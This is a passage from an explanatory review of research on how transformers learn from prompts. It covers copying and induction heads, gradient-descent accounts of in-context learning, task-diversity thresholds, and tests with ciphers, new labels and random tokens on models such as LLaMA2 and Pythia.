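One attention head in the last layer does most of the copying. Todd and colleagues moved its output from sequences where the model could copy the answer into sequences where it couldn't. This raised the probability of the answer by 0.91 when the exact fact had appeared and by 0.48 when only the reversed fact had. The head raised the score of the token it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when that token was wrong because order mattered in the group.

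For problems with an identity element, a second head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the identity letter. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the pattern typical of identity problems, the model gave both letters nearly equal scores. When they also inserted a false fact that one letter was the identity, the model scored the other letter higher.

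Cancellation also combines two signals, one that raises the scores of all letters in the group and one that lowers the scores of letters already ruled out. The researchers found a small part of the last attention layer's output that carries each signal. Swapping the group membership signal between sequences produced the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. They had trained their method to find a part with this effect, so the high figure is less surprising than it would be for a component chosen in advance.

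They also wrote a program for each strategy and measured how many problems it could solve. Each row of the table counts only problems that the strategies in the rows above can't solve, and the figures are averages over different sequence lengths. Associativity means chaining several facts together.

| Strategy | Random sequences | Sequences where copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 67.9% | None |
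| Commutative copying | 12.1% | None |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All strategies | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The model's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The first column shows that an ordinary accuracy score would mostly measure copying, which could easily hide the many other things the model can do.

The totals overstate the share of the model's success that the five strategies explain, making it look nearly complete. The model was right about 60% of the time on sequences built to require associativity. If it also solved 60% of the problems in the associativity row, the strategies would account for about 78% of the sequences without copying, not 84.7%. That would leave about 9 points of the model's accuracy unexplained.

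During training, copying appeared first, then identity recognition and cancellation improved together, and associativity came last. Gao and Gao saw a similar order in checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models, where copying repeated labels appeared before matching by class. The 1-billion-parameter version never learned to match by class.

The model was nearly perfect on eight-element groups it had never seen in training, so it hadn't just memorised particular groups. It failed on arbitrary tables of answers that follow no laws. Any good method should fail on such a table when it can't copy the answer, because the other entries don't determine the missing one.

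Todd and colleagues' model clearly carries out procedures, but it learned them in training. Every sequence obeys the same laws, so cancellation always works, and the model doesn't have to discover from the prompt that the method is valid. It uses the prompt to work out which letters belong together, which one is the identity and which answers are already taken.

### How far results from small models reach

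Training a small transformer on one task shows what the architecture can learn from that data, but a language model trained on ordinary text may have learned something different. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) provide a direct comparison by training transformers the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on the ABA and ABB task.

On almost the same task, their small models developed abstraction heads like those in the first stage of Llama 3 70B's circuit, but not the induction and retrieval heads that follow. Instead, the models stored the two words of the unfinished line in separate directions of the residual stream. They then rotated these directions, depending on the rule, so that the output layer could read the right word.

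The training data also determined which method a model learned. Li and Webb changed the internal representation of the rule at the end of the demonstration and measured the flip rate, which is how often the answer switched to the one given by the other rule. When any word could appear in any role during training, the flip rate was 98%. When each word always appeared in the same role, it was near zero, although the models still answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly. Those models could rely on where each word usually appears, and with a small vocabulary they failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

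More varied data usually produced the abstract method sooner. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the flip rate when models first became accurate was 5% for those trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten. Language models train on far more varied text, so it is plausible that they learn abstract methods too. But variety isn't the only factor, because Gao and Gao's small models developed a repeat signal only when copying was sometimes wrong.

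Li and Webb found that a network with no attention, and therefore no abstraction heads, also reached a flip rate of 100%. A high flip rate therefore shows that a network represents the rule separately from the words, but not which mechanism it uses.

The studies of pretrained models avoid this problem, but their tasks are still narrow. Gao and Gao's circuit covers short sentences with two labels, and they exclude instructions, longer tasks and prompts with many classes. However, they found that 189 heads identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B, when tested in the instruction-tuned version, kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations. The largest model in any of these studies is Llama 3 70B, and all the tasks require a short answer without written reasoning.

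## Do transformers learn a general learning algorithm during training?

The small algebra transformer that Todd and colleagues studied learned a few methods for one kind of problem. A stronger version of the procedure-learning explanation is that training can give a transformer a learning algorithm, a general way to fit a rule to data, which it then runs on the demonstrations in each prompt. The algorithm would be the same for every prompt, as an induction head's search is, but the rule it fits would come from the demonstrations and could be one that never occurred in training.

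Researchers mostly test this idea on linear regression, because they already know the best method for it and can compare a transformer's answers with that method's.

### Learning linear functions from a prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer from scratch on prompts made of numbers. For each prompt, they drew a random list of 20 weights, *w*. Each demonstration was a random input *x* with 20 coordinates, followed by the output *w* · *x*. The weights changed with every prompt, so the model could infer them only from the demonstrations.

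On the paper's error scale, a model that always answers zero scores 1. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the demonstrations, reaches an error of 0 after 20 demonstrations. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorisation can't explain this result. The model had seen 32 million lists of weights in training, but even the closest of them would give an error of about 0.2. A second model, trained on only 10,000 different lists, did nearly as well as the original, even though the closest of its lists would give an error of about 0.5.

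They also tested whether the model was reusing the outputs of similar inputs. In one test, every coordinate had a fixed sign across the demonstrations, but the query's signs were random, so the query was unlike all of them. The error was 0.062 after 20 demonstrations and 0.004 after 40, three to seven times the usual error. The mismatch therefore reduced accuracy, but averaging the outputs of the nearest inputs did far worse.

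The transformer had not learned least squares exactly, though. Least squares works equally well at any input scale, but the transformer's error after 40 demonstrations rose to 0.30 when the inputs were a third of their usual size and to 0.58 when they were three times their usual size.

Garg and colleagues trained separate models on other kinds of functions. One learned functions in which only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, and nearly matched Lasso, a standard method that assumes most weights are zero. Another learned small decision trees. After 100 demonstrations its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. These models probably did so well because they had been trained on the same kind of function they were tested on. Their algorithms generalize to new functions of that kind, which is a much narrower ability than learning anything from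 a prompt.

### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Garg and colleagues measured how well their models learned, but did not identify the algorithm. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They showed that one attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on a small linear model, using the demonstrations as training data, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

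For *N* demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, the squared error of a linear model with weights *w* is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step of size η that starts from *w* = 0 gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i$$

The prediction for the query is therefore

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention head can compute this sum with $x_q$ as its query, the inputs $x_i$ as its keys, the outputs $y_i$ as its values, and an output matrix that multiplies the total by η/*N*. This head differs from an ordinary one only in leaving out the softmax, which makes it "linear" attention.

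Suppose the hidden rule is "twice the first number plus the second", and the prompt has two demonstrations, (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3. The query is (2, 1), so the right answer is 5. The dot products of the query with the two inputs are 2 and 3. With η = 1, the prediction is ½ (2 × 2 + 3 × 3) = 6.5.

One step overshoots, but more layers can correct the error. In the construction, each layer also updates the demonstrations by subtracting from each output the part that the new weights already explain. The next layer repeats the calculation on what remains and adds the result to the prediction:

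| Layers so far | Left of the first output | Left of the second output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 5.125 |

The step size has to suit the data. If every input in this example were three times as large, the right answer would be 15, but the first step would predict 175.5. A fixed step size could therefore be one reason Garg and colleagues' model did badly on inputs of unusual size, though other algorithms could fail in the same way.

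### Is this still matching?

The formula for one step of gradient descent weights each demonstration by how closely it matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer that computes this step is equivalent to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples.

The gradient step does differ from the pattern matcher defined at the start, whose weights add up to one. That matcher would give the two outputs weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and predict 2.6, and it could never predict a value above 3. The gradient step can predict values outside the range of the outputs in the prompt because its weights can add up to any amount and can be negative.

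The bigger difference comes with more steps. The query (2, 1) is the sum of the two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), so for a linear rule the right answer is the sum of the outputs, 2 + 3 = 5, and the correct weights are 1 and 1. A single step gives weights of 1 and 1.5 because it depends only on how similar each input is to the query. Further steps also account for how the inputs relate to one another, which brings the weights closer to 1 and 1. The result is still a weighted sum of the outputs, but finding the weights requires solving a small problem. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly argue that the kernel-smoothing view is limited because it considers only one layer.

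### Do trained transformers use the construction?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression and compared them with hand-constructed weights that implement gradient descent. A single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly those weights, apart from a difference in scale. It also made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its error grew in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. This evidence is unusually strong because it covers the weights as well as the behaviour.

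Deeper models did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, so that later steps work faster, could match them. Matching a five-layer model closely required tuning ten numbers. These models clearly do something like gradient descent, but a variant with adjustable parts is easier to fit to a model than a fixed algorithm is.

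When the softmax used in ordinary transformers was restored, a single attention head couldn't match one step of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, because one could cancel most of the distortion that the softmax causes in the other, but they still didn't match it fully.

The construction also needs each input and its output to be in the same token, but text isn't arranged that way. When the researchers put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer model used its first layer to join them and then matched one step of gradient descent. The first layer works much like the previous-token head in an induction circuit, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent on the prompt. They also expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

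### Objections from real language models

All of these results come from small models trained on synthetic data, each tested on the same type of problem it was trained on. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a prompt from the claim that language models end up with such weights after training on ordinary text. The regression studies support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second.

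Shen and colleagues also compared the construction with LLaMA-7B. More than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's query and key matrices would be zero, while far fewer of LLaMA's are even close to zero. This objection is weaker than it seems because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match. A model could store the same information along different directions, which would fill in most of the zeros.

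The order of the demonstrations is a better test. It affects a language model's answers but not the result of ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that gradient descent could process the examples one at a time, which would make it sensitive to order too. Shen and colleagues tested two such versions. Across ten orderings of eight news stories, LLaMA's predictions varied significantly more when the stories were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them with either version.

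They also compared fine-tuning with in-context learning directly. Fine-tuning LLaMA on eight demonstrations gave 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on film reviews, and it took hundreds of examples to get results comparable to those from a few demonstrations in the prompt. The two methods also favoured different tokens. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, while a transformer that did one step per layer could take only a few dozen steps. They updated either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the model that might act as the small linear model.

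### Two meanings of gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues re-examined a different claim, by Dai and colleagues, that demonstrations change a language model's internal activations in the same way as fine-tuning on those demonstrations would. One layer can compute the gradient of the small linear model in von Oswald's construction, but fine-tuning uses the gradient of the entire transformer, which is far more complicated.

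To test the claim, Deutch and colleagues measured the similarity between the change that demonstrations cause in each attention layer's output and the change that fine-tuning causes, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. On film reviews from SST-2, the similarity was 0.05 in a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.09 in an untrained model with random weights. The untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets in this comparison. Since an untrained model can't learn from demonstrations, the similarity can't be evidence of how a trained model learns from them.

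A second measure, based on changes in attention, gave the claim more support. The trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, by a large margin on one (0.31 compared with 0.05).

Another problem is that fine-tuning changes an early layer using errors computed after the last layer, but when a model reads a prompt, an early layer can't use anything from later ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer learns only from its own prediction. Average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but was still low. These results count against the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the whole model, though they don't rule out gradient descent on something much smaller inside it.

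### An exact equivalence between prompts and weight changes

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that the effect of a prompt is always equivalent to a change in the model's weights. This proof does not supply the missing evidence that models learn from prompts.

In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to an MLP, whose first operation is to multiply it by a matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output at the query when the prompt has no demonstrations, and $a_D$ the output when it has them. Dherin and colleagues ask how *W* would have to change for the block to give the same result without the demonstrations. The smallest change that works is

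$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_D - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *a* gives $Wa + W(a_D - a) = Wa_D$, because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$. This is exactly what the MLP would have received with the demonstrations present.

With single numbers instead of vectors, suppose that *W* is 4 and that the demonstrations raise the attention output from 2 to 3. The product of the two rises from 8 to 12. Without the demonstrations, changing *W* from 4 to 6 would also give 12. Some change to *W* can always match the effect of the demonstrations, provided the original attention output isn't zero.

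The theorem therefore holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model. It would hold both for a model that only copies and for one that works out a rule, so it can't help decide between pattern matching and procedure learning. A model that had learned a rule from the demonstrations could apply it to every new query, but this equivalence needs a different weight change for each one. The model also never computes the change, and calculating it requires first running the attention layer with the demonstrations in the prompt.

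Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes that has the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, because any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The result would matter more if the loss measured success at the task. They show that it can for linear attention, but only with specially chosen weights, much like those in von Oswald's construction.

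Their experiments provide some evidence that the theorem can't provide. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the weight changes pointed in a similar direction to those from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. In another experiment, they fitted a single weight change to replace the demonstrations for many queries at once. With enough queries (up to 100), it also worked well on new ones. This is closer to what "learning a rule" should mean, since the same change works across queries. But the model had a single layer and the task was again linear regression, where one fixed set of weights is the right answer. The same experiment on a language model, with a task that it can't already do, would be much more informative.

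### When does training produce a general method?

A transformer trained on regression doesn't always learn to solve new problems, and may only recognise ones it stored in training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different training tasks (each task is one list of weights) and kept the total number of training examples the same.

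When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian average over those tasks. It did as well as possible on them but couldn't solve new ones. Training on many more tasks enabled it to solve new ones. For the smaller models, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks, above which they learned in much the same way as a model continually trained on new tasks.

A model above the threshold does not make the best possible predictions on its training data. If training includes only 5,000 tasks, the best predictor would store all 5,000 and rule out any others. A model that solves new tasks falls short of this optimum, and it can generalise only because it does.

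The variety of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how different the tasks need to be. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length 1, or a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed point, then tested them on tasks from the whole sphere.

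With training angles below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks from the region they had trained on, but worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°.

The generalization is less impressive when these angles are converted to shares of the sphere. In ten dimensions, most of the surface lies near the equator, so the region within 120° covers about 94% of it and the region within 135° covers more than 99%. A model trained on half the sphere still did worse on the other half. But the last 6% includes tasks very unlike those in training. The task directly opposite the fixed point is 60° from the nearest training task, and a model that answered as if it had been given that nearest task would do no better than one that always answered zero. The models that solved the opposite task must have had a method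 that worked beyond the tasks in their training data.

The narrower models did better than least squares on tasks from their own region when the prompt had few demonstrations, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and found three outcomes. Some models solved only the tasks from training, and some solved new tasks from the same region. Others solved tasks from anywhere on the sphere, which required both many training tasks and a wide region.

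### Why a general method can fade

Even after a general method appears, further training can replace it. Singh and colleagues described this in 2023. In their later work on handwritten characters, the models also came to rely on pairings stored in their weights.

Gibson and colleagues explain why this happens in their transformers trained on Markov chains, where the general method was an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of training chains, but storing the chains takes longer when there are more of them. The induction head therefore forms first above the lower threshold of about 94 chains.

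But storing the chains eventually gives better predictions on the training data. With ten possible states, the induction head has to estimate up to 100 probabilities from the sequence, while a network that has stored the chains only has to identify which one produced the sequence, which takes less evidence. Training therefore keeps pushing the network towards storage, and the general method fades. Gibson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting.

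The fading stops when there are too many chains to store. This upper threshold is hard to observe, because a network that hasn't switched yet might still do so with more training. Gibson and colleagues instead measured how long the general method lasted with *K* chains and fitted a curve in which this time grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(K_{\max} - K)^{2}}$$

The time becomes infinite at $K_{\max}$, which gives the upper threshold of about 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had stored, gave about 5,000.

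The recognition circuit turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and passes the average to an MLP, which predicts the next state. The average works like a task vector. When the researchers moved it from one chain's sequence to another's, the network predicted according to the first chain. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one layer from the MLP cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten, while the part that encodes the pairs made little difference. The main limit on storage therefore seems to be retrieving the right probabilities rather than telling the chains apart.

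When the average vector had enough dimensions to hold all 100 probabilities and training included enough chains, the simplified circuit could also predict new chains about as well as an induction head. So finding a task vector inside a model doesn't show that the model is only recalling a known task. A method that works on new tasks may still be only matching, since the general method in Gibson and colleagues' transformers was an induction head.

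The ability to take a new mapping from the prompt fades, but the network still uses the prompt, because it has to read the sequence to identify the chain.

These thresholds come from small models trained on synthetic data, with a fixed set of tasks that occur about equally often. Ordinary text has no fixed set of tasks, and some tasks are far more common than others. A language model could therefore store the common ones, such as translation between major languages, and still need a general method for the rare ones. That would fit the mixture of recognition and learning in the experiments with random and abstract labels, but results from these small networks cannot establish a threshold for language models.

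## Can a model learn from a prompt a task it has never met?

Small transformers can learn new linear functions from a prompt, but they were trained only on such functions. A language model's training text covers so many tasks that it is hard to find one the model has never met. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *ICL CIPHERS* that there is no straightforward way to define a new task. Researchers can search training data for similar text, but such searches are unreliable, and many developers don't release their data. More often, researchers change a familiar task until it is unlikely to have occurred in training.

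### Ways to make a task new

| Change | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the labels | "positive" becomes "por" | The inputs and how to classify them |
| Replace words in the inputs | Every "school" becomes "apple" | The labels and the remaining words |
| Build prompts from random tokens | 40 ids node → ids | Common operations, such as copying |
| Invent symbols for a formal problem | Does this string have an even number of zeros? | Possibly the problem itself |
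| Put a whole language into cipher | French with its letters swapped | Grammar and word order |

A new prompt can pose a familiar task. A particular long string of random zeros and ones is unlikely to appear in any training document, but many documents explain how to count the zeros in one. A new task can also become familiar. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests chatbots on invented rules, reports that ChatGPT seemed to recall parts of at least one rule weeks after a pilot session.

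### New labels against new inputs

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, compared three explanations of what a model does with demonstrations. It might select one known task, run a learning algorithm, or combine several known tasks. If *f* is an ordinary classification task, they made two new tasks from it:

$$y = g(f(x)) \;\;\text{(new labels)}, \qquad y = f(h^{-1}(x)) \;\;\text{(new inputs)}$$

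The function *g* replaces each label with an unrelated token, so that "positive" becomes "por" and "negative" becomes "Ne". Pan and colleagues used a very similar test with meaningless labels. The function *h* leaves the labels alone and replaces the text of each input in a fixed way, including the template words "Review" and "Sentiment".

The experiments tested LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two sets of reviews and one set of news stories. With new labels and 32 demonstrations, LLaMA2-70B scored above 80% on average. With new inputs, it scored about as well as guessing (41%) or worse, even when the demonstrations filled its context window. The new inputs did contain something to learn, since logistic regression, a simple method that gives each word a weight, reached about 50% from the same demonstrations.

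Li and colleagues used macro-F1, which penalises a model for neglecting a class. A model that gave every input the same label would average about 26% on these datasets, so the scores below 41% don't mean that the model learned the opposite of the task.

Success with new labels is good evidence against the first explanation, since a model that could only select a whole known task would be unlikely to answer "por". Li and colleagues also reject the second explanation. They argue that the two new tasks are essentially the same, so a model with a general learning algorithm should be able to do both.

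But the tasks are the same only for a learner that treats every word as an arbitrary symbol. With new labels, a model can still read the review and judge it, so it only has to learn which label goes with which judgement. With new inputs, it has to learn what hundreds of replaced words mean. Thirty-two short reviews provide little evidence about most of them, and some words in the query won't have appeared in the examples. A model that ran a good learning algorithm on the *meanings* of texts would do well on the first task and fail the second, because scrambling removes the features that the algorithm needs. The experiment is therefore evidence against a learning algorithm that works on raw words, but not against learning in general. LLaMA2-70B failed to learn even the little that logistic regression learned, though replacing every part of the prompt may have made it harder for the model to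 recognise that the prompt contained examples.

The researchers also tested the label replacement alone, with demonstrations such as "positive → por". They drew 500 random mappings and always included the pair needed for the query in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. LLaMA2-70B scored about 93% with two or four labels, but only 59.8% with the 14 labels of DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. A linear model trained by gradient descent on the same pairs scored 99.9%. Li and colleagues found no correlation between the two methods' scores across mappings, and took this as evidence that LLaMA2 doesn't use gradient descent. But the linear model scored 99.9% almost every time, and a correlation is hard to detect when one set of scores hardly varies, so the difference in accuracy is more informative.

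### Does the model combine tasks it knows?

Li and colleagues favour the third explanation, in which the model first judges the review and then converts its judgement into the new label. They have three pieces of evidence:

- Mappings that LLaMA2-70B learned well alone were also easier to learn as part of the full task, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42.
- Familiar kinds of mapping were easier. On DBpedia's labels, the model scored 95.8% when each label became a synonym, 84.5% when it became an antonym and 59.8% when it became a random token.
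- Chains of synonyms can lead to words that look unrelated. "Company" leads to "firm", and "firm" (as an adjective) to "adamant". In this way "positive" can become "tang" and "negative" can become "or", and the model still scored above 90%, though it generally did worse with longer chains.

The correlation would also appear if some tokens were harder for the model to produce. The synonym chains show that an arbitrary-looking mapping can be broken into familiar steps, but not that the model takes those steps. Labels related to the input may just be easier for the model to learn.

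The circuit that Gao and Gao traced fits well with the idea of a combination. In this circuit, the model uses knowledge from training to classify each sentence, then searches the prompt for the label stored with that class. On this account, the model learns only which label belongs to which class from the prompt. That is less than learning a new procedure, and it would explain why models handle new labels easily but struggle with new inputs.

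### Partly scrambled text

Fang and colleagues designed a gentler test of learning from new inputs. They replaced only some of the vocabulary, and swapped words only with others of similar frequency. They also chose demonstrations that included the replaced words from the query, so the model had a chance to learn what those words stood for.

They compared two kinds of cipher. In the reversible kind, a given word always has the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" throughout the prompt. In the irreversible kind, "love" gets a different random replacement each time, and nobody could work out the original text. Both ciphers alter the same words, so the difference in accuracy should measure what the model gains from the consistent pattern. Here is that difference with 20 demonstrations, in percentage points:

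| Dataset (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon reviews (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande, resolving a pronoun (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The reversible cipher was easier in 13 of the 16 cases. On Amazon reviews, its advantage for Llama 3.1 8B grew to 10.1 points with 50 demonstrations. The advantage was no larger in the 70-billion-parameter version. Fang and colleagues conclude that models can decipher new text from examples, and argue that the gains are small because the task is hard.

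The models may not have deciphered anything, though. If "love" always becomes "today", favourable reviews in the prompt will tend to contain "today". When the query also contains "today", a model can answer "positive" by matching the word, without working out that it stands for "love". The irreversible cipher destroys these matches, so on the review datasets the difference in performance between the two ciphers could come from matching repeated words just as well as from learning a cipher. Matching words to labels wouldn't help much on HellaSwag, where the right ending can have any letter. But a reversible cipher also keeps repeated words the same *within* a question, which might make the right ending easier to spot. Testing both ciphers without demonstrations would show how much this matters.

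The researchers also used the logit lens to compare how highly the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B ranked the original word and its replacement just before each replaced word. After several occurrences of a reversible replacement, the later layers ranked it above the original. The irreversible cipher showed no such trend. This difference would be good evidence of deciphering if the model ranked "today" higher only where "love" belongs, but it may rank "today" higher everywhere because the prompt has repeated it so often. Measuring the rank of "today" before other replaced words would distinguish these explanations.

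### Random tokens

With random tokens, neither knowledge of word meanings nor memorised text can help. Niu and colleagues built four tasks this way, and ran 1,000 prompts in each version on ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and several Llama models. Some of their results are:

| Task | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the token that followed a ten-token sequence | 99.9% | 100% |
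| The same, with ten unrelated tokens inserted in each copy | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Give the label that goes with one token in the input | 99.4% | 100% |
| The same, with ten distracting tokens | 66.9% | 71.8% |
| Output the first of four tokens | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Output the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Output the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Output the last | 90.1% | 99.1% |

All the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters were nearly perfect at plain copying. Since the sequences were random, Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can't be only memorisation.

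A basic induction head should be able to do the task in the second row. The inserted tokens differ between the two copies, but the token just before the answer is the same in both, so a head that matched only that token would find the right place. The lower accuracy suggests that the models also rely on matching a longer stretch of tokens, as some later induction heads do.

The task in the set closest to a new rule is "take the second token", which a model can't work out by searching for similar strings. The models mostly didn't learn it. Pythia 12B scored 22.4%, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four tokens at random. It did much better on the first and last tokens, perhaps because they stand next to a separator or an arrow that an attention head can use to locate them.

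Two further tasks require the model to combine the prompt with knowledge from training. In one, it translates single words. In the other, it completes a sentence such as "If we switch the capitals of Canada and Germany, then Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is". The correct answer, "Ottawa", isn't in the prompt and contradicts what the model learned in training. Copying appeared abruptly between training steps 512 and 1,000, but translation improved gradually over most of training, and performance on the swapped capitals fluctuated.

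### Is copying an algorithm?

Niu and colleagues also reject the opposite view, that models run a symbolic algorithm. Such an algorithm should work equally well on any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues had written that induction heads complete patterns regardless of what the tokens are. To test this, Niu and colleagues sorted tokens by their position in the tokenizer's list, which roughly tracks frequency because the tokenizer adds common strings first. All the models copied less accurately when the tokens came from further down the list. The correlation between position and accuracy was about −0.7 or stronger in the larger models.

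More training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The magnitude of the correlation fell from about 0.95 at step 1,000 to 0.7 at step 20,000, then stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tokens was also similar across model sizes. Niu and colleagues infer that neither more training nor larger models would remove the effect, although their evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

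The result refutes the claim that induction works equally well on all tokens. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the model runs an algorithm, because a network can carry out the right steps imprecisely. An induction head finds a match by comparing vectors, and the vectors for rare tokens get less training. In the invented "violet tram" example, a match scored 4, so the head gave "tram" 93% of its attention and raised its probability to 92%. If a match between rarer words scored only 2, the attention would fall to 65% and the probability to 69%, so the same procedure would fail more often.

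### Formal problems with up to 100 examples

Most of these tests used a few dozen demonstrations at most, so the models might have needed more. De Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025, revised February 2026) is a much larger study. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine formal problems with up to 100 examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. He expects they would do better but still have trouble with complex tasks.

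De Wynter uses a definition from learning theory, under which a model has learned a task only if its error stays low on inputs from *any* distribution, not just the one that produced the examples. He generated the inputs with random automata (simple machines that emit one symbol at a time) and made some test sets increasingly unlike the examples. He also deliberately mislabeled 5% of the inputs, so a model that had learned the task would score at most 95%.

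The table shows the best average accuracy across models for each problem. The last column gives the best result from three ordinary learning methods, which he didn't run on mazes, paths or sums.

| Problem | Language models | Ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | None |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 84% |
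| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77% | None |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | None |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 61% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | None |

Guessing would score 50% on every problem except the last. The language models got most of their best results with 50 or 100 examples, far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains.

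De Wynter emphasises the 31-point difference between finding "abcabb" and checking a maze solution because automata with a fixed amount of memory can do both. He argues that a robust learner would do about equally well on such closely related problems. But problems in the same formal class aren't necessarily equally hard to learn from examples. Finding "abcabb" only requires spotting six letters in a row, while checking a maze solution requires following a route through the maze.

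The comparison with ordinary methods is also uneven. The ordinary methods did better on three of the five problems they were tested on, but they learned from 2,000 examples, while the language models had at most 100.

### What the extra examples do

In some prompts, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words and kept the examples intact. This lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 57% to 32%, averaged over all numbers of examples. As the number of examples grew, however, the models became nearly as accurate with random words as with the real description. This is hard to explain if models identify the task from the words of the instructions, but a model could still recognise a problem such as parity from the examples alone.

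Part of the improvement with more examples came from models learning the answer format rather than the task. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. With two examples and no description, the average score on parity was 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most answers can't have been valid. When he separated format errors from wrong labels, the improvement with more examples was less steep.

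Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples. The average decline was slight with examples alone, and about three times as steep when the examples included written reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but is not robust, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the relations that define the task. That conclusion is reasonable for the strings and mazes where the models were close to guessing, but too strong for "abcabb", where they scored 94% out of a possible 95%.

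### Tests on newer models

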